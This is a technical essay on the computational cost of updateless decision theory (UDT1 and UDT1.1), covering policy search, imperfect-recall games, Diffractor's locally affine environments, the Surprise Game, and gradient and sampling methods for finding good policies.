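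On the fixed-response reading, the agent compares only two maps at each step, but it needs to know its other 1,022 responses. It could start with a guessed map and go through the histories one at a time, keeping every change that helps. One pass takes at most 1,023 new evaluations, and the agent may need many passes. Even then, it may end at a map that is only locally optimal, like the guard who turns left at both doors.

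In ordinary planning problems, the next observation depends only on the history and the action the agent has just taken. The agent can then find the best map with little computation by using backward induction, which solves the last step first. With n = 10, there are 512 histories of nine observations. For each of them, the agent compares two actions by averaging the utilities of the complete histories that could follow, and records the better action and its value. It then uses these values to solve the 256 histories of eight observations, and continues back to the empty history. This takes 2 × 1,023 = 2,046 evaluations.

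The number of evaluations in backward induction still doubles with every step, but it grows much more slowly than in a search of every map. Backward induction over thirty steps takes about as many evaluations as searching every map over five.

It works because the best action after one history doesn't depend on what the agent would do after another. The same thing happens in a single step. Let P(x) be the probability of input x, and let f(x, y) be the payoff for response y to that input. If P does not depend on the map g, then

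max_g Σ P(x) · f(x, g(x)) = Σ P(x) · max_y f(x, y).

The left side compares complete maps, and the right side finds the best response to each input separately. With four inputs and two possible responses to each, the left side compares 16 maps, while the right side needs only eight payoffs.

Diffractor points out that this equality can fail if Omega can predict the agent's responses to all four inputs, because Omega can then set a separate payoff for each of the 16 combinations. The payoff for one response then depends on the other three, so in general the agent has to check all 16. Backward induction also fails in Counterfactual Mugging, where an agent using it weighs only what happens after tails and so keeps its $100. Searching a long tree takes a lot of computation with any of these methods, but the double-exponential growth comes from environments that can react to the whole policy.

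### Agents without a memory bound

In a 2010 discussion of UDT1.1, a commenter raised a more basic problem. An agent can't assume a limit on how much memory it will have, so it can't assume a limit on the length of its inputs, and it therefore has infinitely many maps to search.

Another commenter replied that a problem statement is always finite, even if it describes something infinite, so the agent's task is to turn a finite description of the problem into a finite description of the solution. The first commenter agreed, but thought this did not fix the algorithm as Dai had written it. Dai had left the utility function and the mathematical intuition as black boxes, so he didn't have to explain how they handle infinite histories. But the search over maps is an explicit part of UDT1.1, and an agent that evaluates infinitely many maps one by one never finishes.

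There may not be a best map. If Omega pays more the larger the number you name, with no upper limit, then for any map, another that names a larger number does better. The first commenter also noticed that UDT1 has a similar problem, because both versions may have to sum over infinitely many sequences of execution histories, and the sum may not be well defined.

The second commenter replied that Dai's algorithm defines an optimal decision but does not specify how to compute it, and that a real agent would get as close to the optimum as its resources allowed. This seems right as a defence of the definition, but it leaves open whether a finite agent can get close.

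*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) is about idealized agents that interact with an environment indefinitely. It proves that in ordinary environments, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that knows its environment can compute a policy as close to the best one as it likes. One condition is that the agent discounts later rewards by a computable rule. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, the rewards after the tenth step have less than 0.1 percent of the total weight, so ignoring them makes very little difference.

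But the environments in that proof react to what the agent has actually done. If Omega instead pays the agent today according to what it would do after a million observations, discounting doesn't help, because the distant response affects an immediate reward.

### An environment that rewards one policy

Diffractor's worst case is an environment that picks out one policy and gives a good outcome only to an agent that follows it exactly. An agent that would act differently after even one history gets a terrible outcome, whether or not that history ever occurs.

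Suppose the rewarded policy has utility 1 and all others have utility 0, and the agent can learn about the environment only by testing policies. With three steps, it needs 64.5 tests on average to find the right one among 128. With ten steps, it needs about 4.5 × 10³⁰⁷. A cleverer order of testing wouldn't help, because a policy with one wrong action scores the same as a policy with seven.

Improving one response at a time also usually fails. With three steps, 127 policies are wrong. Seven of them differ from the rewarded policy at only one history, so a single change corrects them. No single change improves the other 120, so they are locally optimal even though their value is zero.

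A UDT1 agent could still win if its mathematical intuition were good enough. Suppose it treats its other six responses as independent coin tosses. The right response to the present history then has an expected utility of 1/64, and the wrong one has an expected utility of 0, so the agent responds correctly at every history. But to assign the right response 1/64 rather than 0, it must determine that the rewarded policy is among the 64 that contain this response. If it can only do that by testing policies, it still has to search them.

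If the agent instead has a full description of the environment in a table, the table needs a probability for every combination of a policy and a history. That comes to 128 × 7 = 896 entries for three steps and about 9 × 10³¹⁰ for ten. For three steps, UDT1.1 looks up seven entries for each of the 128 policies, so it reads the table once. The search is therefore slow relative to the number of steps, largely because the table is so long, but it is not slow relative to the table's length.

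Some environments have shorter descriptions. With ten steps, the environment that rewards a single policy can be described in 1,023 bits, one bit for each action in that policy, and an agent that can read this description doesn't need to search. Most environments that react to the whole policy can't be described this briefly.

### Diffractor's case for restricting the environments

Diffractor concluded that nobody can make UDT practical while allowing every possible environment, and blamed the attempt for about a decade of slow progress. Choosing a policy in advance with UDT1.1 requires an enormous amount of information about how the environment would react to each possible policy. The usual problem statements include this information in the prior, with no account of how an agent could have obtained it.

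The argument relies on a comparison with learning theory, which studies when an algorithm can learn an unknown rule from examples. Suppose a rule labels each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings true or false. If the rule could be any function, an agent that has seen the labels for 1,000 strings knows nothing about the other 24, and roughly 16.8 million functions still fit the evidence. Learning is possible only if the rule belongs to a more limited class. Diffractor thinks that the class of environments that can react to a whole policy is even less manageable than the class of all functions on ten-bit strings.

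The proposal is to choose a class of environments with more structure and look for an algorithm that eventually does well in all of them. The agent would learn which environment it is in, including who can predict it and how well, and then account for those predictors in its plans. Diffractor's main candidate class, locally affine environments, limits how the effect of an action on the next observation can depend on the rest of the policy.

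An obvious objection is that an agent that learns about its environment is updating. Diffractor replies that this objection makes sense only because people are vague about what the updateless agent's prior contains. Diffractor expects that a prior that led to good behaviour would give most of its weight to a learnable class of environments, but allows that this may not hold for the precise definition of learnability.

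To choose a map, an agent also has to calculate numbers such as the expected utility of acting a certain way after a certain history. These numbers are much like observations, because the agent doesn't know them in advance and they affect what it does, but the map has no entries for them. Diffractor considers adding them to the tree, which makes the tree far larger. If the agent in the ten-step example also learned one bit from a calculation at every step, it would have 349,525 decision points, and the number of maps would have more than 105,000 digits. Choosing among these maps would take still more calculations, whose results would not be in the larger tree either.

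Diffractor's argument is convincing against UDT1.1 as an algorithm to run, but weaker against UDT1.1 as a definition of the best policy, which is how the second commenter in 2010 understood it. The games with buttons and numbered copies have so few inputs that an agent can apply the definition directly.

### The best map and a stable one

Game theorists have studied decision problems with imperfect recall, such as the absent-minded driver's, in detail. In this restricted class, the environment can react to a policy only by putting the agent in positions where it has to use that policy. This covers predictors that run copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor more generally as a part of the environment whose policy is some function of the agent's. The simplest case is a copy, whose policy is the same as the agent's.

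The size of such a problem is the size of its decision tree, with all payoffs and probabilities written out. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. Efficient algorithms can find the best policy for an agent that never forgets anything. With imperfect recall, finding the best policy is NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that it remains NP-hard even if no input occurs twice in one run, the agent has only two responses to each input, and the tree is four moves deep.

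A larger version of Dai's game with the numbered copies gives some idea why. Suppose Omega numbers the two copies using one of the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 1), chosen with equal probability. Each copy sees only its own number, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. An agent that chooses A on odd numbers and B on even ones always wins.

Suppose the agent's map is A on 1 and 2, and B on 3 and 4. The agent wins with two of the four pairs, so each copy expects $5. Changing the response to one number doesn't help, because each number appears in one winning pair and one losing pair, and the change would make the winning pair lose and the losing pair win. The agent has to change two responses to reach the best map.

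With a longer list of pairs, finding the best map is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. This problem asks for a division of a set of points into two groups that splits as many of the listed pairs as possible. A locally optimal map, meaning one that no single change improves, splits at least half of the pairs. If a number had the same response as more than half of its partners, switching its response would split more pairs. So in this game, a locally optimal map is always worth at least half as much as the best one.

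Other games have no such minimum. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a game like that of the forgetful guard. If we raise the payoff for turning right twice to a million, turning left twice is still stable but is a million times worse than the best policy.

Finding a locally optimal map is easier than finding the best one, but can still take a long time. In the game with pairs, every useful change wins at least one more pair, so the agent runs out of improvements fairly soon. If the pairs have unequal probabilities, the agent may make a great many changes that each gain almost nothing. It can avoid this by ignoring gains smaller than some tolerance ε, which limits it to at most 1/ε changes when utilities are between 0 and 1.

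The 2024 results have the same pattern. They compare three tasks for a single agent, each at a fine and a moderate level of precision. The fine tolerance may be exponentially small in the size of the tree, while the moderate one shrinks only polynomially as the tree grows.

| Task | Fine tolerance | Moderate tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any policy reaches a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
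| Find a policy that no change to one input's response improves | PLS-complete | Efficient |
| Find a policy that meets Taylor's condition | CLS-complete | Efficient |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers an algorithm can check efficiently. PLS contains problems that an algorithm can solve by making repeated improvements until no more are possible, though this may take very long. CLS is a similar class for improving the value of a smooth function step by step, and researchers believe it is smaller than PLS. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the hardest problems in either class, but these problems are probably easier than NP-complete ones. The results in the middle row assume a fixed limit on the number of responses to each input. Tewolde and colleagues proved the PLS result using the version of the maximum cut problem in which one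 point at a time may change groups.

The first task stays NP-complete for any constant tolerance below one eighth of the range of payoffs. An agent therefore can't make the search easy just by accepting a policy slightly worse than the best.

It also cannot find all the stable policies and take the best. The globally optimal policy is itself stable, so this would mean finding the best policy overall. The 2023 paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any stable policy reaches a given value, under either notion of stability.

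UDT1 can also be computationally hard. The 2024 paper proves that the first task is NP-hard even for an agent with one input, which it receives at most twice, in a world without chance. UDT1 and UDT1.1 search the same options in this case, as they do for the absent-minded driver. If the agent may choose probabilities, the task is hard for both versions because they must find the best mixture of many possible actions.

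Tewolde and colleagues ask whether their results mean that causal decision theory is more suitable for agents with limited computing power. But a policy that satisfies causal decision theory is easier to find partly because the theory sets a weaker test, as Dai's version of the driver's problem showed.

Better memory would remove the difficulty. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure how much an agent loses by forgetting, using the ratio between what it can get if it remembers everything it once knew and what it can get without this memory. In one of their examples, the best policy is worth 3/2 with the memory and 2/3 without it, a ratio of 2.25. In general the ratio has no upper limit, and it is NP-hard to compute or even approximate for a single agent. They also found that better memory can lower the payoff of an agent that settles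 for a stable policy, although an agent that chose the best policy could always ignore the extra information. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) extends this work to the value of information more generally.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so typical problems may be easier. The 2026 experiments by Tewolde and colleagues give some evidence on this. The global solver, Gurobi, finished only on trees of up to about 100,000 nodes in one family of problems and 20,000 in the others. Methods that look only for a stable policy handled some trees with nearly two million nodes in under 20 seconds. In the reported cases where Gurobi finished, these methods also found an optimal policy.

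The gradient and regret matching methods did less well on some randomly generated problems. On one with 24,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had found a policy worth 0.72, while typical runs of these methods reached between 0.66 and 0.68. The researchers also constructed a problem in which all of these methods end at a policy that is arbitrarily bad compared with the best.

An agent could safely settle for a stable policy if it knew that its expected utility was a concave function of its probabilities, which means roughly that the function has no separate peaks and no valleys. The function is concave in the original driver's problem, but it curves the other way in Dai's variant, so a stable policy there can be poor. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) shows that verifying concavity in games with imperfect recall is computationally hard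 in general.

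## The urn and the Surprise Game: when single responses are enough

An agent can choose its responses one at a time if the value of each doesn't depend on the others. Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, contains a problem of this kind. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one by one without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its input is the list of colours drawn so far.

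The agent receives a logarithmic score for each prediction. If it states probability s for red, it scores log₂ s when the ball is red and log₂(1 − s) when the ball is white. Scores are never above zero, and a confident wrong prediction scores far below it. The agent wants the highest expected total over all ten draws.

In Dai's sample run, the agent first predicts red with probability 1/2. The ball is red, so the agent next predicts red with probability 4/9. That ball is red too, and the next prediction is 3/8. Each number is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as an agent that updates would predict. But UDT1 has no updating step, so it must arrive at these numbers another way.

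Take any history of draws. Let r be the prior probability that this history occurs and the next ball is red, and w the prior probability that it occurs and the next ball is white. The agent's prediction s after this history adds

r · log₂ s + w · log₂(1 − s)

to its expected total, and this is highest at s = r/(r + w), the ordinary conditional probability of red. After one red ball, r is 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9 and w is 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18, so s = 4/9. The agent has not ruled out the histories that begin with a white ball. They still count towards its expected total, but this prediction has no effect on them.

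The ten balls can come out in 252 equally likely colour orders. With the best predictions, the agent scores −log₂ 252, or about −7.98, whatever the order. If it predicted 1/2 every time, it would score −10.

Dai suggested that the agent could deduce the right rule. Failing that, it could generate random functions from histories to predictions, calculate the average score of each, and keep the best. This is a search over input-output maps, and Dai described it months before he made such a search the definition of UDT1.1. The urn problem doesn't need this search because the agent can treat each history separately. It may have to predict after any of 671 histories. If it uses whole percentages from 0 to 100, the number of maps has 1,345 digits, but treating each history separately takes only 671 × 101 = 67,771 evaluations.

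### Utilities that add up

The urn is easy because expected utility has the form

EU(f) = c + Σ u_x(f(x)),

where c is a constant, the sum runs over all inputs x, and each term u_x depends only on the response to x. Changing one response then changes the total by the same amount whatever the rest of the map looks like, so the best response to each input gives the best map. Two features of the urn produce this form. The predictions don't affect which balls come out, and the total is a sum of separate scores.

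Choosing single responses can fail even when expected utility is linear in each response separately. In Dai's game with the numbered copies, each copy expects 10p + 10q − 20pq dollars. This is linear in p for any fixed q, but the cross term, −20pq, makes the best p depend on q.

Even without cross terms, UDT1 finds the best map on only one of its three readings. On the fixed-response reading, the urn agent predicts correctly even if it is badly wrong about what it would say after other histories. On the correlated reading, those beliefs matter. If the agent is certain that it states the same probability after every history, it says 1/2 after a red ball, because 1/2 is the best constant prediction. It says 1/2 after every other history for the same reason, so its belief is true, and it scores −10. To do better, it has to treat its other predictions as unaffected by the present one.

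The proof-based reading has a different problem. The agent can't prove what total follows from saying 4/9 after a red ball, because its other 670 predictions also contribute. It would have to look for proofs about how the total differs between two responses with everything else equal, and Slepnev doesn't describe UDT1 that way.

Choosing each response separately can work even when expected winnings include a cross term. In Slepnev's instruction game with fair coins, let a and b be the probabilities that the agent obeys "press 1" and "press 2". The agent's expected winnings include the cross term 150ab, so obeying one instruction is worth more if the agent also obeys the other. But obeying each instruction is better whether or not the agent obeys the other, so the agent can still choose each response separately.

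Diffractor mentions that it may not work in a common situation, where an agent can take a safe option or pursue an opportunity that it might fail to exploit. Suppose the safe option is worth 0.5, and the opportunity is worth 1 if the agent exploits it and 0 otherwise. If the agent pursues the opportunity with probability p and would then exploit it with probability q, its expected utility is 0.5(1 − p) + pq.

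An agent that expects to waste the opportunity takes the safe option. But if it always takes the safe option, changing q doesn't change its expected utility under the prior, so on the fixed-response reading it has no reason to become an agent that exploits opportunities. It can get stuck with an expected utility of 0.5 when 1 is available. An agent that updates has an advantage here, because it exploits the opportunity once it has it. Backward induction also finds the best map.

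### Radner's theorem on teams

An updateless agent with several inputs is like a team with one member for each input. Economists have studied teams, whose members share one goal but base their decisions on different information.

*Team Decision Problems* (Radner 1962, first circulated as a discussion paper by Radner and Marschak in 1955) gives the classic result for teams in which no member's decision affects what another member observes. For a class of such teams whose payoff is smooth and strictly concave in all the decisions jointly, there is only one best plan, and any plan that no member can improve alone is that plan.

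Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, give a version that one can write down exactly. Without constraints on the decisions, the team's payoff is

2 Σ ν_i d_i − Σ Q_ij d_i d_j.

Here d_i is member i's decision, ν_i is a quantity that the team may be uncertain about, and the fixed numbers Q_ij say how the decisions interact. The second sum must be positive unless every decision is zero. The best plan δ then satisfies, for each member i and each thing y_i that this member might observe,

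Σ_j Q_ij E[δ_j | y_i] = E[ν_i | y_i].

Each equation holds when member i can't do better, given what i knows and what i expects the others to do. By the theorem, the equations together have exactly one solution, so satisfying them one member at a time is enough. Groves and Radner apply this to managers who share out scarce resources among enterprises, and compare the task to that of an engineer who programs a set of computers with limited communication.

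The result allows cross terms as long as they aren't too large. Suppose an agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, a for one input and b for the other, and the payoff is 2a + 2b − a² − b² − ab. The best a for a given b is 1 − b/2, and the best b for a given a is 1 − a/2. Starting from b = 0 and improving one number at a time, the agent chooses a = 1, b = 1/2, a = 3/4, b = 5/8, and so on. Both numbers approach 2/3, which is the best map and has a payoff of 4/3.

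If the cross term is −3ab instead, the payoff is no longer concave. The map with 2/5 for both inputs is worth 0.8, and changing either number alone lowers the payoff. But the map with 1 for one input and 0 for the other is worth 1.

Concavity adds little for an agent that chooses among definite actions and may randomize. In the copies game and the guard's problem, expected utility is linear in the probabilities for each input when the others are held fixed. Such a function can be concave only if it has no cross terms between inputs, and then it is already a sum of separate terms, one for each input. Radner's condition covers additional cases when the responses are quantities, such as predictions or amounts of a resource. A concave payoff can also arise when one input occurs more than once, as in the original absent-minded driver problem.

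### Locally affine environments

Diffractor asks which environments suit an agent that chooses one response at a time. The question concerns the earlier model, in which the probability of each new observation can depend on the agent's entire policy. In a locally affine environment, the probability of a given next observation, such as rain, is a constant plus a separate contribution from what the agent does after each possible history. The effect of one response on the next observation therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the policy.

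This greatly shortens the description of an environment. By Diffractor's rounded count, a general environment with n steps takes about

|A|^(|O|ⁿ) · |O|ⁿ⁺¹

numbers to describe, because it can react differently to every policy. A locally affine one takes about

|A| · |O|²ⁿ⁺¹.

There are roughly |O|ⁿ histories after which something can happen, |O| possible next observations, and roughly |O|ⁿ other histories at which any of |A| actions might have an effect. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, considering single responses instead of entire input-output maps reduces the number of combinations from about 4 × 10³¹¹ to about 4.2 million.

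Diffractor defines a strong and a weak version of locally affine environments. In the strong version, the formula gives a valid probability for every policy. The weak version requires only that the numbers for the possible observations sum to one, so some may be negative or greater than one. It is useful because it can approximate almost any smooth environment near a default policy by replacing each curved function with its tangent at that policy.

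The approximation can be very inaccurate far from the default. In the earlier three-step environment, which rewards a single policy and punishes all others, an agent whose default is the rewarded policy has a probability of 1 of getting the good outcome. Raising the probability of a wrong action by 1 percentage point at any of the seven decision points lowers that probability by 1 percentage point. The tangent applies the same rate to changes of any size, so it gives a policy that is wrong at all seven points a "probability" of 1 − 7 = −6.

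Diffractor also expects that working out what to do will take much less time. But a short description does not make the best map easy to find. In the earlier game with pairs of numbers, Omega gives two copies different numbers, and they win if they choose differently. A locally affine environment can reproduce this game with one agent. The agent sees its number and chooses A or B. It then sees its choice and its partner's number, and finally whether it has won, which depends on what it would have chosen if given the partner's number.

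The chance of each observation depends on only one response, so this environment is locally affine, even in the strong sense. But the chance of winning comes from multiplying those chances, so it depends on pairs of responses, and finding the best map is still the maximum cut problem.

### One room with a monster

Diffractor's Surprise Game is a smaller example of the same gap between observations and utility. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. If it fights, it wins and gets 1 when the monster is unprepared, but loses and gets 0 when the monster is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability that the agent fights.

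Call that probability p. The chance of a fight is p, and the chance that the monster is unprepared is 1 − p. Both are affine in p, but winning requires both, so expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

Always taking the safe reward is worth 0.5, and always fighting is worth nothing. The best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/16, or 0.5625.

The same thing can happen in any locally affine environment with several steps. The probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of its observations. Each of these probabilities may be a sum of contributions from single responses, but multiplying them introduces squares and cross terms, so expected utility can be a complicated polynomial.

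The Surprise Game has one input, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 search the same options. If the agent may return a probability, both find 1/4, and if it must return a definite action, both take the safe reward. Diffractor uses the game to show that local affineness doesn't make UDT1 optimal, but the game as it stands doesn't quite show this. Diffractor adds that in fancier variants the best response in one place can depend on the policy elsewhere, and those are the cases in which the two theories choose differently.

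### Two rooms

A simple variant has two rooms, one red and one blue, and the agent enters one of them with equal probability. It fights with probability p in the red room and q in the blue room. Each monster is prepared with the probability that the agent would fight in the *other* room. The rewards are the same as before, so the agent's average utility is

0.5 + 0.25p + 0.25q − pq.

| Policy | p | q | Average utility |
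|---|---|---|---|
| Never fight | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always fight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fight a quarter of the time in both rooms | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5625 |
| Fight only in the red room | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Fight only in the blue room | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

If the agent acts the same way in both rooms, the game is equivalent to the original, and the agent can get at most 9/16. It does better by treating the rooms differently. For example, an agent that fights only in the red room always finds the red monster unprepared, because it would never fight in the blue room. UDT1.1 finds the two best maps and uses its tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

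On the fixed-response reading, UDT1 does better by fighting in the red room whenever q is below 1/4. Suppose the agent assumes in each room that it would play safe in the other. It then fights in both and gets nothing, although fighting in either room would have been right if its assumption about the other had been true. On the correlated reading, an agent that is certain it behaves alike in both rooms fights a quarter of the time and gets 9/16. Its belief is accurate, but acting on it leaves the agent with 3/16 less than it could have got.

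### Improving the policy a little at a time

Since finding the best map may be impractical, Diffractor proposes that the agent settle for a good one. The agent starts with an estimate of its own policy and calculates the gradient, which is how fast expected utility would rise or fall as each probability changed. It then shifts the probabilities slightly in the direction that raises expected utility, and repeats.

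The slope of the agent's utility is 0.25 − q with respect to the red room's probability, p, and 0.25 − p with respect to the blue room's probability, q. Suppose the agent changes each probability by one tenth of its slope at every step. If p and q start equal, they stay equal because their slopes are equal. If both start at 0.5, their distance from 1/4 shrinks by 10 percent per step, and the agent's utility approaches 9/16 but never passes it.

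Now suppose the agent starts at p = 0.26 and q = 0.24. The difference between p and q grows by 10 percent per step. After 34 steps, q has reached zero and p is just above one half. After 20 more, p reaches 1, so the agent fights only in the red room and gets 3/4. If p had started slightly below q, the agent would have reached the other winning map.

A slight asymmetry is enough here because no map worse than the two winning ones is stable under small changes. But if the forgetful guard starts out turning right with probability below 1/3 at both doors, each step makes him more likely to turn left, and he ends up turning left twice for a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

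Diffractor hopes that policies have so many separate probabilities that gradient ascent will usually find some way to improve them. This is a conjecture from experience with other high-dimensional problems, and a large number of inputs doesn't guarantee it. For example, the guard could face ten doors, with a payoff of 1 for ten left turns, 2 for ten right turns and 0 for any mixture. If he starts with the same probability of turning right at every door, that probability now has to be above about 48 percent for him to reach the better map. Even from 50 percent, he improves very slowly, because the slope at each door is only about 0.002.

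### Playing the better action outright

Diffractor also proposes a cruder rule that needs only one gradient calculation per decision. The agent works out which action it would be best to take slightly more often, then takes that action with certainty.

In the one-room game, an agent fights if it thinks its chance of fighting is less than 1/4, and plays safe if it thinks the chance is more than 1/4. It therefore can't confidently predict its own action and be right, because being sure of one action makes it take the other.

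Suppose the agent gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them much as a betting market does. If the inductor regularly put the chance of fighting below 1/4, the agent would always fight, and the inductor would learn to raise its estimate. It would likewise learn to lower an estimate that was regularly above 1/4, because the agent would then never fight. Diffractor therefore expects the estimate to settle very near 1/4, sometimes just above it and sometimes just below, so that the agent fights about a quarter of the time without using random numbers.

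Diffractor's argument is informal and assumes that the agent's beliefs work properly. The agent's payoff also depends on what the monster knows. If the monster can only estimate a 1/4 chance of a fight, the agent averages 9/16. If the monster can calculate exactly when the agent will fight, it is prepared every time. The agent then gets nothing from the quarter of its decisions in which it fights and 0.5 from the rest, averaging 0.375, which is worse than never fighting.

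With two rooms, the crude rule can be very fast. An agent that expects to fight with probability 0.26 in the red room and 0.24 in the blue one fights in the red room and plays safe in the blue one. It gets 3/4 immediately, whereas gradual improvement took 54 steps to settle. But if it expects to fight with probability 0.24 in both rooms, it fights in both and gets nothing.

### Sampling with occasional mistakes

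A method that only makes improvements can't leave a map like the guard's left-left. One solution is to let the agent sometimes make things worse. A reader commenting on Diffractor's first post pointed to their own earlier proposal, which uses this idea to coordinate local decisions. The proposal is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a large set of possibilities through a sequence of random steps.

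The proposal is for players with a common payoff, which can represent one agent with different inputs. They play many practice rounds before the round that counts. These may be real earlier games or simulations of similar ones. In each practice round, a shared random number picks one player, and all the others repeat their last action. The chosen player also usually repeats its last action, but with probability

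e^(α(m − U))

it picks a new action at random. Here U is the payoff in the last round, m is a lower bound on the payoff, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Players therefore experiment more when things are going badly.

For any given α, the long-run probability of each combination of actions is proportional to e^(αU). When e^(αU) is multiplied by the probability of moving from that combination to one that differs in a single action, the two factors containing U cancel, so the product is the same for every such move in either direction. Once the combinations have these probabilities, the flow from one to another equals the flow back, so the probabilities stay constant. With a large enough α, the players spend almost all their time at the best combinations, so their expected payoff comes as close to the maximum as the designer likes. This is a theorem, unlike Diffractor's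 expectation about gradients.

When a different player chooses between fighting and safety for each of the two rooms, with α = 10 and m = 0, the players follow one of the two best maps about 96 percent of the time in the long run and average about 0.74. They can reach those maps only by experimenting, and if they start from "never fight", the first change takes about 300 rounds on average. The guard can also escape from left-left, because he occasionally tries a wrong turn and may then correct the other one. With the same settings, he takes about 88,000 rounds on average to reach right-right.

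A commenter on the original proposal raised this concern about slowness. The author replied that the aim was to solve the theoretical problem, and that a correct formal decision theory would be valuable even if it took exponential time to run. The method also doesn't help agents with different goals coordinate, since it leads them to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Will early commitments bind forever?

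Local affineness also lets Diffractor study an old worry about updateless agents. If such an agent commits to a policy before it has learned anything, it might keep following a foolish early judgment no matter how much evidence it collects.

Diffractor uses an influence measure. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and two possible observations. In a locally affine environment, switching from action 0 to action 1 after a history b′ changes the chance of the next observation after another history b by a fixed amount. The absolute value of this change is the influence of b′ on b. An influence of 0.03 means the switch changes the chance by 3 percentage points. In the two rooms, the agent's action in the red room has an influence of 1 on whether the blue monster is prepared.

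The most important case is influence on the first observation, before the agent has any history. When deciding what to do after some history, the agent can compare this influence with the prior probability of reaching that history. It will mostly act for the good of its present situation if the probability is larger, and will tend to act for the good of what happens at the start if the influence is larger. Diffractor presents this comparison as a rule of thumb because the agent also influences many other situations.

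Suppose an agent's response after a particular sequence of coin tosses has an influence of 0.01 on the first observation. A sequence of five tosses has a probability of about 0.03, so the agent mostly considers its response's effects in the present. With ten tosses, the probability falls to about 0.001, and the effects at the start matter more. Agents with long histories are always in situations that were very improbable beforehand, so it might seem that they must always give priority to the start.

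In a strong locally affine environment they can't do so very often. Suppose one policy always chooses, after every history, whatever raises the chance of a given observation, and another always chooses whatever lowers it. The chance under the first policy exceeds the chance under the second by the sum of all the influences. Both chances lie between 0 and 1, so that sum is at most 1.

This also limits how often an agent defers to the start. An agent defers after a history when its influence on the start exceeds the history's probability. The expected number of times it defers is the sum of the probabilities of all such histories, which is smaller than the sum of their influences and so at most 1. An agent with a long life should therefore expect to defer for only a small fraction of it.

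The environment that rewards a single policy shows what happens without such a limit. Near the rewarded policy, each of the agent's responses has an influence of 1 on the good outcome, so in the three-step version the influences sum to 7. If this environment is in its prior, the agent may believe that any deviation, however late, would have ruined things at the start. No later observation can refute that belief. Diffractor thinks beliefs of this kind should constrain an agent only to a bounded extent.

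Diffractor would like to prove a stronger guarantee for agents that live indefinitely. Let m_b(h_i) be how much the agent's action after the first i observations of a history h influences an early situation b, and let μ(h_i) be the prior probability of those observations. The guarantee is that, for every early situation and every infinite history, the average of m_b(h_i)/μ(h_i) over the first n steps falls to zero as n grows. The fraction of occasions on which the agent defers to any given early situation would then shrink to zero.

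A slightly weaker result follows from the limit on total influence. If nature draws the history from μ, the expected value of the ratio at step i is the sum of the influences of all histories of that length. Adding this up over all lengths gives at most 1, so with probability 1 the ratios have a finite sum and their average falls to zero. A history that is practically impossible under the prior may still be an exception. An agent whose prior was badly wrong could find itself in such a history and might go on deferring.

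The limit also applies to each early situation separately. After a thousand steps, an agent has a thousand past situations that its present response might have influenced, and each can slightly affect what it should do now. Diffractor's ratio measures the effect of any one of them, but to outgrow all its early mistakes, an algorithm would also have to keep the total effect small.
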